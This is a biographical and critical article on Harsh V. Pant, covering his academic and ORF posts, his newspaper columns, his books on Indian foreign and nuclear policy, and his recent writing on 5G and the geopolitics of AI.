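# Harsh V. Pant: career, books and writing on technology

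## Education, academic posts and the Observer Research Foundation

Harsh V. Pant is an Indian scholar of international relations who writes on Indian foreign policy, Asian security and nuclear weapons. He is Vice President for Studies and Foreign Policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi, a public policy think tank founded in 1990. He has held academic posts at King's College London since 2006, most recently with the King's India Institute, the college's centre for research and teaching on contemporary India. The college's *Professor Harsh V Pant* page lists international relations theory, security studies, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, Asia-Pacific security and South Asian politics among his research areas.

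Pant's work often uses the terms of realism, the view that power, and above all the conduct of the strongest states, determines most outcomes in world politics. He treats this view almost as an axiom in the introduction to *Contemporary Debates in Indian Foreign and Security Policy* (2008), where he writes that the decisions of great powers "more than anything else, determine the trajectory of international politics". He concludes that India, as a minor power with no leverage, could do little except criticise the strong, so for decades it got by on slogans about third world solidarity and nuclear disarmament. Realists also expect states in a multipolar system, one with several great powers, to find it harder to tell allies from adversaries and so to miscalculate more often, and they warn that a fight between two powers may draw in the rest. In 2008 Pant saw a multipolar order forming in Asia,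 while the United States still dominated the world as a whole, and he named China's future conduct as the region's great uncertainty.

Non-alignment was India's Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc, though this did not mean it was equally friendly to both. Shidore's *India's Multialignment and Democratization of the International Order* describes how President Richard Nixon backed Pakistan in the 1971 war and deployed an aircraft carrier group off the Indian coast, and how India's leaders became deeply suspicious of Washington.

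Strategic autonomy is India's aim of keeping its freedom to decide each issue for itself while working with several major powers. In Pant's account, non-alignment served this aim by keeping India out of the two blocs, and the policy began to break down when the blocs disappeared. He thought India might keep professing non-alignment for rhetorical reasons, but that in practice it had no option except to cultivate the major powers. Whether India can do so without losing some of its autonomy is disputed. In 2008 some Indians were warning that closeness to Washington would turn the country into a client state, and Pant replied that India was taking care to court other powers too. Sullivan de Estrada's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* describes a similar balance, in which India deepens its cooperation with the United States but resists any binding commitment or hierarchy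 that would limit its choices.

### Education

Pant's official biographies leave out where he studied, what he studied and when he finished. He had a doctorate by December 2012 at the latest, since the US Army War College published his monograph *India's Changing Afghanistan Policy* that year under the name "Dr Harsh V Pant". His two main institutions, King's and the Observer Research Foundation, list no degrees in their profiles of him. Chanakya University in Bengaluru, where he is a visiting teacher, gives the subject and university of several of his colleagues' doctorates on its faculty list, but for Pant it gives only his posts in London and New Delhi.

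### King's College London

Pant probably joined King's in January 2006, the start date given in his entry on The Org, a commercial directory of organisations and their staff. The entry also lists him as a Professor of International Relations from that month, which cannot be right, because he was still a Reader, the British rank just below full professor, some years later. An author note on the *Handbook of Nuclear Proliferation* page at Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, describes him as a Reader in International Relations in the Department of Defence Studies, an associate of the King's Centre for Science and Security Studies and an affiliate of the India Institute. The note probably dates from between 2008 and 2013, because it includes his 2008 book among his most recent and omits *India's Afghan Muddle*, published in 2013.

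Pant had become a professor by about the middle of the 2010s. Policy Forum's *Harsh V Pant* profile, which lists a 2015 book among his works, describes him as Professor of International Relations in both Defence Studies and the India Institute, where he had previously been an affiliate. The Wilson Center's *Harsh V. Pant* profile, written a little later, calls this a joint appointment. More recent biographies mention only the India Institute and don't explain when or why Defence Studies was dropped.

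In May 2026 King's listed Pant as a Visiting Professor at the India Institute, but his ORF biography in the middle of that year gave his title there as Professor of International Relations. The difference matters because universities generally give the visiting title to people whose main job is elsewhere, which would fit Pant's senior post in New Delhi.

The King's page is out of date in other respects, so it may be unreliable even about the university's own staff. It still describes Pant as ORF's "Director, Studies and Head of the Strategic Studies Programme", a title he no longer held by about 2023. Its book list stops at 2018, but the page includes a post in Delhi that he took up in July 2020, so most of the text seems to date from around then.

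The *Professor Harsh V Pant* page from AIDIA, an Asian institute for diplomacy and international affairs, repeats the King's biography almost word for word, including the old ORF title and the order of the visiting posts. However, it gives Pant's title at King's as Professor of International Relations. The most likely explanation is that King's once used that wording, then changed the title to Visiting Professor and left the rest of the paragraph alone. If so, ORF and others have kept repeating the earlier title. No source gives a date for the change, and King's has not explained it.

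The college page also lists him under the Global India European Training Network, an EU-funded programme for doctoral students, and advertises his webinar talk on India's reoriented foreign policy in the Indo-Pacific. Another of the institute's events covered the rivalry between India and China in the Himalayas after the border clash of June 2020, their most violent confrontation in decades.

While at King's, Pant also held several visiting posts. The Org lists him as a non-resident fellow in US-India policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, from September 2012 to August 2017. He was also a visiting fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India, a visiting scholar at McGill University's Center for International Peace and Security Studies, and an emerging leaders fellow at the Australia-India Institute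 in Melbourne. In India, he was a visiting professor at the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore and Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, and the King's page also lists O.P. Jindal Global University in Sonipat. The biographies give no years for the posts other than CSIS.

### The Observer Research Foundation

ORF began on 5 September 1990, a year before India opened up its economy, and first worked on economic reform. According to its own description on Eurasia Review's *Observer Research Foundation* page, it brought leading Indian economists and policymakers together to present *An Agenda for Economic Reforms in India*, hoping to build a consensus for change. It is a private, not-for-profit body whose stated purpose is to influence public policy. It has its headquarters in New Delhi and centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata, and it manages the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy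 conference in the capital. In 2020 the University of Pennsylvania's index of think tanks ranked it twentieth in the world.

The family of Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, helped set up ORF. Prashant Jha reported in the *Hindustan Times* in August 2015 that Reliance had supplied 95 per cent of the foundation's budget until 2009. By the time of the report, its share had fallen to an estimated 65 per cent as ORF raised money from government, foreign foundations and other donors. These are press estimates from more than ten years ago, so they are a poor guide to the budget in 2026. ORF maintains that it operates independently. Critics in the Indian press, including the magazine *The Caravan*, have questioned how far a body with this history can keep private and public influence apart.

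Pant was first a visiting fellow at ORF, a post his Policy Forum profile already lists as a past one. According to The Org, he joined on a longer-term basis in September 2016, while he was still a professor in London. His title was then Distinguished Fellow and Head of the Strategic Studies programme, according to both his Wilson Center profile and his author biography at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Both also list him as a current fellow of CSIS. That fellowship ended in August 2017, so they probably describe his first year at the foundation.

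By 2018 or soon afterwards, Pant had become Director of Studies while continuing to head the Strategic Studies Programme. The *Harsh V. Pant* profile from Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, gives the new title alongside books published in 2018. He still held the post in 2021, according to the author note on Abbey's page for *America and the Indo-Pacific*. He kept it for at least a short time after that, since the note on Abbey's page for *India and Global Governance* gives the same title and mentions two books from 2021 as already published.

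Pant then became Vice President, probably no later than 2023. Chanakya University's faculty list gives his full title as "Vice President — Studies and Foreign Policy" beside a portrait uploaded in April 2023, though the caption may be newer than the photograph. The same title appears in his entry on T20 India, a website for India's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which ran until November 2023. The Org dates his vice presidency from September 2016, but it makes the same mistake here as with King's, attaching his latest title to the date he first arrived.

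His present title covers both the foundation's studies and its work on foreign policy. ORF's biography does not describe his duties. It shortens the title to "Vice President", apparently as an abbreviation, as does the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Harsh V. Pant* page, which dates from April 2026 or earlier. Business Standard's *Harsh V Pant* page used the longer title in December 2025, as did Webindia123's news report *BRICS summit will test India's diplomatic mettle in more ways than one* on 10 September 2026. ORF lists only Asian security as his current research interest.

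### Honorary and advisory roles

Pant has been honorary director of the Delhi School of Transnational Affairs, part of the University of Delhi, since July 2020. ORF, the Chicago Council and Business Standard all list him as director. The *Harsh V Pant* page of engage4more, an agency that hires out speakers, calls him "Director Emeritus", which would normally mean that he had stepped down. That page is less reliable, because it also lists him as a Distinguished Fellow at ORF, a rank he held years ago.

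As late as August 2026, Chanakya University's *Prof. Harsh Pant* page also listed the Delhi post as current, but this counts for less because the page still listed him as a CSIS fellow, nine years after that fellowship ended. The best evidence that he still holds the Delhi post is the biography from ORF, his employer, which correctly lists the CSIS fellowship as past and the Delhi post as current.

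He sits on the advisory council for Chanakya's chair in international relations and is distinguished visiting faculty on its fellowship programme in the social sciences. AIDIA lists him as an advisory board member of the South Asia Democratic Forum, a think tank in Brussels. The listing also gives his old title of Director of Studies, so it is good evidence that he was on the board around 2020 but poor evidence that he still is.

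The website for India's 2023 Think20, the forum through which research institutes submit proposals to the G20, lists Pant as an expert. It does not link him to any task force, chairmanship or paper, so his exact role is unclear.

None of these is a government post. The speakers' agency advertises Pant as having "advised across continents" and says his ideas shape conversations in ministries, but it names no ministry, committee or appointment. The ORF and King's biographies do not include these claims. On this evidence, any influence he has on policy comes through his research, teaching and published arguments.

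### Columns and commentary

Pant has written for newspapers for at least fifteen years. In 2011, while based at King's, he wrote from London for The Japan Times, an English-language daily in Tokyo. The newspaper's *Harsh V. Pant* page has columns from that spring on India's stake in Kazakhstan, the Chinese and Indian defence budgets, and India's decision to abstain when the UN Security Council authorised a no-fly zone over Libya. By 2017 he was writing regularly for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, on subjects including Nepal, Pakistan and the Indian-backed port at Chabahar in Iran. When Britain withdrew its candidate for the International Court of Justice that November and India's nominee kept his seat, Pant credited "smart and aggressive diplomacy by India". ORF's biography also lists the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Hindustan Times*, the *Telegraph* and *The National* of the United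 Arab Emirates among the newspapers he has written for.

Much of Pant's recent commentary has appeared in Indian outlets, often with co-authors who also write for ORF. Its main subjects are the great powers and India's room for manoeuvre among them, with artificial intelligence added in 2026. Two of his columns for the Indian broadcaster NDTV appeared a week apart in August 2025. In the first, Pant and Atul Kumar argued that India and China were mending relations out of necessity, though trust was still scarce, and that a multipolar world has no permanent allies or lasting rivals. In the second, on Donald Trump's pressure on India, Pant and Vivek Mishra suggested that Washington saw India as a softer target than China because India trades far less with the United States. They thought this was a miscalculation because the consequences were proving more political than economic.

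A column from 22 December 2025, on NDTV's *Harsh V. Pant* page, is in slight tension with the August column. In it, the same two authors asked whether India was becoming "collateral damage" in America's tariff wars and observed that middle powers were increasingly adjusting their trade policies to avoid a confrontation with Washington. The August column had stressed the political harm of pressuring India, while the December one focused more on how readily middle powers give way. Both can be true, since a government may resent pressure and still yield to it, but the December column is closer to the realism of Pant's 2008 book, in which strong states set the terms.

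He reads American policy in much the same way. Writing alone in January 2026 about Trump and Venezuela, he argued that structural constraints limit any US leader's ability to disengage from conflicts abroad, including Trump's. This is a realist explanation, which emphasizes America's position in the world and gives little weight to its president's character. In another NDTV column, on Vladimir Putin's 27-hour visit to India, he treated the trip's strategic message as more important than the agreements it produced.

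Defence is a larger part of his work for the news site ThePrint. On 28 May 2025, after that month's fighting between India and Pakistan, it published an article of his under a headline describing China as the real danger the conflict had exposed. In August he wrote about the Indian armed forces' readiness for amphibious operations, and in November about India's choices if the United States resumed nuclear testing. In February 2026 he wrote about the debate over spheres of influence and what it meant for India's position.

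Reporters also ask him for comment. In September 2026, before a meeting of the leaders of the BRICS countries (named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), he told an interviewer that getting the members to agree was a significant diplomatic test for India.

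## Books on Indian foreign and security policy

Pant's books, like many of his columns, examine how much freedom India has among stronger states. He wrote the early ones alone and two of the later ones with Yogesh Joshi, a specialist in nuclear and security policy. He has also edited several collections, for which other people wrote most of the chapters.

### Iran, Israel and the 2008 book

In the *Asian Survey* article *India and Iran*, Pant (2004) asked whether the two countries were forming an "axis". They had announced a "strategic partnership" the year before, while the United States was seeking closer ties with India and treating Iran as an enemy. Christine Fair, in the Wilson Center's *The "Strategic Partnership" Between India and Iran*, thought the friendship would last. Pant was more skeptical in his 2008 book, where he wrote that no such axis had ever been forming, though India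 had good reason to keep its relations with Tehran steady.

Pant wrote all of *Contemporary Debates in Indian Foreign and Security Policy* himself, and the book grew out of the dispute in India over a nuclear deal with the United States. In Pant's realist account, economic growth meant that India could no longer get by on slogans. Other governments were now inviting it to G8 summits and asking it to share the burden on nuclear proliferation, climate change and Iraq. India had to decide whether to exploit the existing balance of power or keep its distance from all the major powers, whether to lean towards Israel or Iran, and whether to cooperate or compete with China in the search for oil.

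Pant thought Indian governments were settling such questions one at a time, without an overall strategy. Politicians boasted of a national consensus on foreign policy, which he put down to "intellectual laziness and apathy". Since foreign policy wins few votes, parties had little reason to do better. India had replaced non-alignment with an attempt to stay on good terms with every major power at once. He doubted that it could do this for long without significant harm.

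During a visit to India in 1998, the Russian politician Yevgeny Primakov had suggested another course, a "strategic triangle" of Russia, China and India, which many saw as a counterweight to American power. The three foreign ministers began meeting every year in 2002. Pant considered the triangle mostly rhetoric, because each member valued its ties with Washington more than those with the other two. Russia was arming China, which worried India, but Russia distrusted China too much to license full production of its fighter jets there. Trade between India and Russia had fallen for three years running. Pant expected that if one of the three grew much stronger, the others would work against it, perhaps with American help.

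The chapters on Iran and Israel show how he applies the theory. Iran offered India gas and a route to Afghanistan and Central Asia that avoided Pakistan, and both countries disliked the Taliban. Israel had sent India laser-guided missiles during India's 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and by one estimate had sold it $5 billion of military equipment in five years. But Israel saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a threat to its existence. The United States was also hostile to Iran, and could block some of Israel's arms sales to India.

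The conflict came to a head at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, where India voted with the West against Iran in September 2005 and February 2006. American officials had warned that a different vote could kill the nuclear deal, while the Indian government said it had acted for its own security. Pant partly accepts both explanations. He writes that American pressure moved India closer to Washington on the issue, but he also thinks Iran had been a poor friend to India. It had backed a UN resolution asking India to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had failed to condemn the 2001 attack on India's parliament, and was demanding a higher price under a $22 billion gas contract.

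Domestic politics pushed India in the opposite direction. The votes infuriated the Left parties, on whose support the government depended. India also had about 140 million Muslims, who overwhelmingly sympathised with the Palestinians, and about three million Indians worked in the Gulf. Pant therefore expected India to move closer to the American view of Iran without simply following Washington, and to keep buying Israeli weapons while supporting a Palestinian state. He gives inconsistent figures for the region's importance as a supplier. In the introduction he says it meets about 65 per cent of India's energy needs, but in the Israel chapter he says it supplies only a quarter of the country's oil.

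Others judged the votes more harshly. *India Suborned*, an essay from 2005 that Cambridge University Press put online in 2025, attacks the Singh government for abandoning India's independence in world affairs. Pant moved further from that view over time. In *India's Relations with Iran: Much Ado About Nothing* (2011), he returned to the supposed axis. In another article, Pant and Super argued that Indian interests would continue to shape policy towards Iran more than American pressure did, though Pant had given that pressure more weight in 2008.

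In September 2009, a reviewer for the journal *Strategic Analysis* found Pant's book very informative but warned against treating the state as a "billiard ball", a solid object whose internal politics don't matter. The reviewer argued that foreign policy in a democracy has to respond to national sentiment. This criticism is fair to the introduction, but Pant writes extensively about coalition partners, Muslim voters and street protests in the chapters on Iran and Israel. The reviewer also regretted the absence of Pakistan. Pant had explained in the book that he left it out because Indian strategists wanted to think beyond Pakistan, the debate about it offered little that was new, and it came up in almost every chapter anyway.

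The same reviewer doubted that India and the United States could be equal partners when one was so much stronger. Pant had acknowledged this difficulty, warning that neither country was used to partnerships among equals and that India was too proud and too big to accept a junior role.

### China and the nuclear pact

*The China Syndrome* (2010), which Pant also wrote alone, covers India's relations with China, its largest neighbour. He had earlier called China the one constant that Indian foreign policy had to contend with, citing its reaction to India's nuclear deal with the United States as one example. China told India to sign the NPT and dismantle its nuclear weapons, and decided to sell Pakistan six to eight reactors. Pant saw the sale as a message to Washington that China could play favourites too, and as part of a long effort to confine India to South Asia.

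A year later Pant devoted a whole book to the deal, *The US-India Nuclear Pact*, in which he follows three years of negotiation and asks why the two governments persisted. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and India's refusal to sign it had shut the country out of most nuclear trade for three decades. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. The United States would change its law and persuade other suppliers to follow.

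Under the March 2006 plan, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent inspection. The rest stayed closed to inspectors, including the fast breeders, which can produce plutonium for weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether inspectors could enter any breeders it built later. Pant thought the United States had conceded far more than India had.

Pant's central claim is that great powers set their non-proliferation priorities according to strategic interest. In his 2008 account, the Bush administration saw India as a potential counterweight to China, so it made an exception for India that it refused to make for Pakistan. Pant also uses the agreement to argue, in a wider debate in international relations over how much international institutions matter, that they reflect the distribution of power and change when it does.

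Russia's behaviour, which he had described in 2008, is some of the best evidence for this. As late as 2004, Russia refused to sell India enriched uranium for its Tarapur plant, citing the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. It also turned down a request for two more reactors at Koodankulam. Once the American deal was in prospect, Russia promised Koodankulam a lifetime supply of fuel and agreed to sell India four more reactors, even though India still had not signed the NPT.

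Many people in the United States opposed the deal. Most experts who testified before the House Committee on International Relations thought it would weaken the non-proliferation system, and critics feared other governments would conclude that they too could build a bomb without being punished. Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, Ali Larijani, complained of a double standard. Critics also warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Pant replied that research showed India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it might want, that India had never sold nuclear technology, and that a non-proliferation system without India had no credibility.

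These are good answers to the doubts about India's own conduct, but they do less to address the fear about other countries. If the rules follow power, as Pant argues, a government that wants better treatment has all the more reason to acquire power first.

The deal's troubles in India would be hard to explain with a purely structural theory. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had begun the rapprochement with Washington while in office, but once it was in opposition, its former prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee accused the government of surrendering India's right to decide what deterrent it needed. The Left parties objected to closer ties with the United States and nearly brought down the coalition. Several rounds of talks failed, mainly because India's Department of Atomic Energy resisted the deal, especially listing its breeder reactors as civilian.

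In the later book, *The US–India Nuclear Pact* (2012), Pant looks at domestic politics and individual leaders as well as the international system, with special attention to how both governments managed their opponents. Its reviewer in *Strategic Analysis* counted the survival of India's ruling coalition among the stakes, alongside the NPT. The wider approach partly answers the earlier complaint about treating states as billiard balls, without regard to their internal politics.

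*India's Afghan Muddle: A Lost Opportunity*, which Pant also wrote alone, followed in 2013 or 2014, depending on the biography. Afghanistan had already come up in 2008 as a country that India spent heavily on but had trouble reaching. India was one of the Afghan government's five largest donors, but it sent aid through Iranian ports because Pakistan denied it passage.

### The US pivot

In late 2011 President Barack Obama announced a "pivot" of American strategy towards Asia, largely in response to China. Pant and Joshi, then a research scholar at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, examined India's reaction in *The US Pivot and Indian Foreign Policy*. Palgrave Macmillan published the book in November 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so biographies give either year.

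They describe India's policy as hedging. A state that hedges keeps several options open because it cannot be sure how the contest with a rising power will end, whereas balancing means building up its strength or joining others against that power. Sinha (2017), in *Understanding change and continuity in India's foreign policy*, divides the hedge into three parts: India was recasting its relationship with the United States, trying to normalize relations with China, and insuring itself through ties with other Asian states.

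Much of the evidence comes from comparing two prime ministers. Manmohan Singh's second government wanted to stay out of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. In *The US Pivot and Indian Foreign Policy*, a review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Hall (2016) points to the government's noncommittal answers about renewing a defence agreement with Washington and its failure to take up American offers of military technology. The government hoped that restraint would win concessions from China, but Pant and Joshi conclude that it badly misread Beijing. Narendra Modi, who took office in 2014, renewed the defence agreement for ten years. In 2015 Japan became a permanent partner in Malabar, the annual naval exercise India holds with the United States.

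Japan has its own chapter. Its investment in India grew fourteenfold between 2004 and 2013, which helped Japanese firms depend less on China and brought India money for infrastructure. Pant and Joshi also cover Vietnam, Australia, Indonesia, South Korea and Singapore, but they don't think such partnerships can replace American power. Oak (2016), in *The US Pivot and Indian Foreign Policy*, a review for the *Journal of Defence Studies*, adds as a reason that all these countries have strong economic links with China and none wants to antagonise it openly.

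In the book, Pant and Joshi advise India to do more than hedge. They argue that India is too weak to match China through its own military build-up and needs outside help, which the pivot offers. They urge India to engage the United States more enthusiastically, build up its economy and armed forces, strengthen defence ties with other Asian states, and deal with corruption and a lack of strategic vision among its elite.

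Here Pant's reasoning had changed since 2008, when he explained India's interest in Washington mainly by America's unmatched strength. Seven years later, he and Joshi started from America's relative decline but still recommended a closer partnership, because China had become the greater worry. They described China, which he had treated as an uncertainty in 2008, as a rising great power on India's border and "overtly hostile". Pant's opinion of non-alignment had barely changed. Oak reports that he and Joshi doubted that a hedge based on its principles would be enough.

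China was also the main point of dispute among reviewers. Jalil (2017), in *The US Pivot and Indian Foreign Policy*, a review for the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad, objected that Pant and Joshi never seriously consider whether China is a defensive power protecting its position. Jalil thought it was, arguing that it had not challenged any regional or global power militarily. The deadly border clash of June 2020 makes that claim harder to maintain. But one clash does not prove that China wants to dominate Asia, so Jalil's objection still has some force.

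Oak was more sympathetic, but he thought most of the examples of Modi standing up to China were only rhetoric. The suggestion that India and the United States were forming one camp and China and Pakistan another struck him as "cursory". Like Verma in *Book Review*, he noticed that Pant and Joshi had left out the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade agreement at the centre of the pivot's economic side. This was a serious gap, since one aim of the agreement was to make Asian countries less dependent on China. Donald Trump withdrew from it in January 2017, which gave some support to Pant and Joshi's doubts about American staying power.

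Sinha found the idea of hedging plausible but thought the book left it unclear why India hedges and whether the strategy works. Verma did find reasons in the book, including India's attachment to strategic autonomy, its fear of excessive American demands and its doubts about American resolve. It is harder to say whether the strategy works, but Pant and Joshi themselves regard one of its three parts, the attempt to normalise relations with China, as a failure.

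In 2008 Pant forecast that India's ties with the United States "will only grow stronger" if strategic trends held. The nuclear deal went through that year, but the relationship lost momentum towards the end of Singh's second term, as Pant and Joshi acknowledge. It recovered under Modi. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on India, which Washington justified partly by India's purchases of Russian oil. Pant discussed the tariffs in several columns. His forecast was right about the general direction, at least until 2025, but ties did not strengthen steadily as he had expected. Oak had warned in 2016 that new governments in Washington and Tokyo might see India differently.

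The tariffs also bear on Pant's older warning that India could not court every major power for long without facing consequences. India kept up the policy much longer than he seems to have expected, but by 2025 it did face consequences.

### *Indian Nuclear Policy* and the edited collections

In *Indian Foreign Policy*, an overview he wrote alone, Pant still found India surer of its strength than of its role in the world. His next book with Joshi, *Indian Nuclear Policy* (2018), was narrower. It uses recent archival evidence to trace India's nuclear policy from 1948 onwards, and discusses security, status, domestic politics and the part individuals played. China did not test a bomb until 1964, so fear of a Chinese bomb may explain much of what India did later, but it cannot explain the first sixteen years.

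In 2008 Pant had relied more heavily on the international system. He argued that states are reluctant to give up weapons that deter attack because no higher authority keeps them safe. He credited the huge Cold War arsenals with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because allies the superpowers could protect had less reason to build their own. India had long objected to a treaty that let a few countries keep the bomb and denied it to everyone else. Pant saw India's May 1998 tests as the first open challenge to this order by a "responsible" state, with consequences for global security that were "nothing less than revolutionary".

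Pant overstates the effect of India's nuclear tests. His evidence is that in 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, and that Washington later left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But he also gives the American reason for leaving, the missile threat from "rogue" states and terrorists. Both events came after India's tests, but that does not show that the tests caused them. His argument that American pressure failed to reverse India's programme and that Washington eventually adapted to it is better supported. The nuclear pact is good evidence of that.

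Pant also gives leaders and party politics a larger role in the 2018 book than he did ten years earlier, when he mostly treated domestic politics as a constraint on strategy. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, recommended the book for its clarity, and the Stanford historian David Holloway called its judgements shrewd. Both endorsements appear on the publisher's page, so they carry less weight than independent reviews.

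Pant also edited several collections in these years, including *New Directions in India's Foreign Policy* (2018), *America and the Indo-Pacific* (2021, with Kashish Parpiani) and *India and Global Governance*. The contributors' arguments are their own, so the collections are better evidence of his interests than of his opinions. In *India's Foreign Policy: A Reader* (2013), Pant and Kanti Bajpai put Pakistan, which he had left out in 2008, at the core of the subject beside China and the United States. They omitted Japan as secondary, but it had its own chapter in the book on the pivot two years later.

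## Technology and artificial intelligence in Pant's writing

Pant wrote about nuclear weapons and missiles long before he wrote about artificial intelligence. Two chapters of his 2008 book deal with military technology, one on control of India's nuclear arsenal and the other on defence against ballistic missiles.

### Nuclear command and missile defence

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 but did not publish a final doctrine and command structure until January 2003. Pant asked how the new arrangements would affect relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces. Civilians had kept the military out of nuclear decisions almost entirely. When a huge Indian exercise in 1986 led to a crisis with Pakistan, the armed forces did not know whether they had an aircraft or missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead.

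Scholars disagreed about whether new nuclear states could look after their weapons. Kenneth Waltz thought they had every incentive to do so, while Scott Sagan feared that armed forces would follow their own interests and that deterrence might fail as a result. Pant thought there was too little evidence to settle the matter, since most new nuclear states hid their programmes. India was worth studying because it had published its doctrine.

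Under that doctrine, India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, though it kept the option of using them in response to a major chemical or biological attack. Only the prime minister could order their use. A new Strategic Forces Command gave the armed forces a formal place in the chain of command. The government also said it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but it did not explain how they would work if a first strike killed the political leadership. Pant saw a case for publishing the line of succession, since that could make the deterrent more credible.

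Much of the chapter concerns what specialists call the "always/never dilemma". A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. Keeping them ready to fire helps with the first aim but makes the second harder. According to the reports Pant relied on, India dealt with this by storing the parts separately. The Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, a defence research agency held the triggers, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Assembling a weapon took a few hours, which gave leaders time to confirm that an attack was real. If India instead launched on warning, it would have two or three minutes to react to a strike from Pakistan and about ten minutes to react to one from China.

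Pant expected this solution to last only while the arsenal stayed small, because civilians would find it harder to supervise more weapons in more places. Missile range also mattered. India would have to place the short-range Prithvi close to the Pakistani border, so the government might need to let commanders fire it without fresh orders. The longer-range Agni made this less necessary.

In this chapter, Pant lists technology as one cause of policy, alongside a state's strategic environment and its domestic politics. He gives politics at least as much weight as technology. India's civilian leaders distrusted the military, which helps explain why they preferred a retaliatory posture that kept the weapons unassembled.

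The missile defence chapter describes an abrupt change in Indian policy. In June 2000 India's foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, opposed American plans for a system to shoot down incoming missiles, arguing that it would undermine strategic stability and might put weapons in space. A year later India welcomed the plans within hours of hearing them. Pant asks why Indians disagreed so sharply about this and what the dispute meant for foreign policy.

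Supporters hoped that a missile shield would weaken Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first, which they believed had stopped India from responding to militant attacks with conventional force. Protecting India's leaders and some of its missiles would also make its promise not to strike first more believable. Many also wanted American technology and a closer partnership with the United States against China.

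Opponents replied that China would build enough missiles to overwhelm any Indian defence, and that Pakistan might become quicker to use its own missiles. They also doubted that the equipment was worth the money. Pant's evidence on this point is uneven. He credits the newest version of the American Patriot interceptor with a success rate above 95 per cent, but later reports serious questions about whether Patriot works well against missiles. He notes that the United States had never tested the newest version against longer-range missiles, but he does not reconcile the high success rate with the doubts.

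Pant finds an odd alliance among the opponents of cooperation with the United States on missile defence. Supporters of worldwide nuclear disarmament feared that missile defence would destroy arms control, while those who wanted a much larger Indian arsenal feared that dependence on an American shield would hold India back. The pragmatists between them supported cooperation, and Pant thinks events had proved them right, since it had already brought India closer to sensitive American defence technology.

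Pant concludes that the quarrel was really about how India should deal with China and the United States, and that the politics deserved more attention than the engineering. He treats missile defence mostly as an instrument of state power. Yet on the chapter's last page he predicts that technology, rather than arms control, will decide whether countries fully deploy such systems. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, in which governments accept or reject the technology for political reasons.

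### From 5G to artificial intelligence

Pant began writing about digital technology around 2021. He wrote few articles on the subject before 2026, and the four that can be dated all have co-authors.

*India Draws a Line in the 5G Sand* (2021), which Pant wrote with Aarshi Tirkey for *Foreign Policy*, discussed whether India would let the Chinese company Huawei help build its 5G networks. In December 2019 a minister had said that anyone could take part in the 5G trials. India was the world's second-largest market by number of phone users, and Pant and Tirkey thought it had kept its position vague as a bargaining chip. Chinese equipment was also cheaper, which mattered to telecom companies in financial trouble.

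After the border clash of June 2020, India banned more than 260 Chinese apps, and when it announced the companies for its 5G trials in May 2021, Huawei was not among them. Pant and Tirkey noted that India had not formally banned Chinese suppliers, but they expected it to keep Huawei out. They already described a "technological cold war" between the United States and China that could split the world's networks into two spheres. But they attributed India's choice of technology to the border dispute, and gave technology little role in driving the dispute itself.

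Technology has a larger role in *India-US Relationship in a New Tech-Order*, by Pant and Vivek Mishra, which was first published in *The Economic Times* and which ORF dates 14 February 2023. They wrote about a new US-India initiative on critical and emerging technologies, which aimed to support at least 25 joint research projects in fields such as AI, and about cooperation between the two countries' semiconductor industries. They discussed the initiative in the context of American restrictions on chip sales to China, and argued that technology was now central to reshaping the world order. The initiative was too new to be much evidence for this, and the American restrictions were a better example.

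Pant co-wrote two columns for NDTV in 2025. In September, he and Kalpit Mankikar used a possible TikTok deal to discuss how the Trump administration linked economic security to national security. In November, he and Atul Kumar wrote about Chinese operatives who used AI-generated images and video game clips as propaganda to support a claim that Pakistan's Chinese-made fighters had shot down Indian Rafales.

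Batra (2025) examined the low-cost Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the ORF report *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'*. Pant is not credited on the report, so it is not evidence of his views.

### The two columns of 17 February 2026

Pant devoted two columns entirely to AI, both written alone and published on the same day. He wrote them on the occasion of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which followed international AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. His employer, ORF, and its partners had held 22 events in the run-up to the summit, but Pant does not mention these events in either column.

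In his NDTV column *The Great AI Race*, Pant (2026) compares AI to nuclear technology during the Cold War because both moved to the centre of competition between states. He names data, computing power (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems), talent and new algorithms as the sources of influence. He also links control of cloud services, chip supplies and regulatory standards to digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, infrastructure and rules its digital systems depend on.

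Pant sees something like a digital Cold War taking shape. Governments are restricting exports of advanced chips, screening investment and trying to become self-sufficient in important technologies. They are also competing for the lithium, cobalt and rare earths used in the hardware. He expects two separate AI systems to emerge, one fairly open and the other centralised and built around surveillance. Europe would struggle for autonomy, and much of the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) could end up on the margins.

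Pant advises India to build on its digital public infrastructure, data and skilled workforce rather than copy American or Chinese spending, which it could not match. He also wants India to work with like-minded countries to get frontier technology and reliable supplies, but he expects strategic autonomy to limit these partnerships, with India choosing its partners issue by issue. France is his main example of a partner, since both countries want rules that protect democratic values without making either country less competitive.

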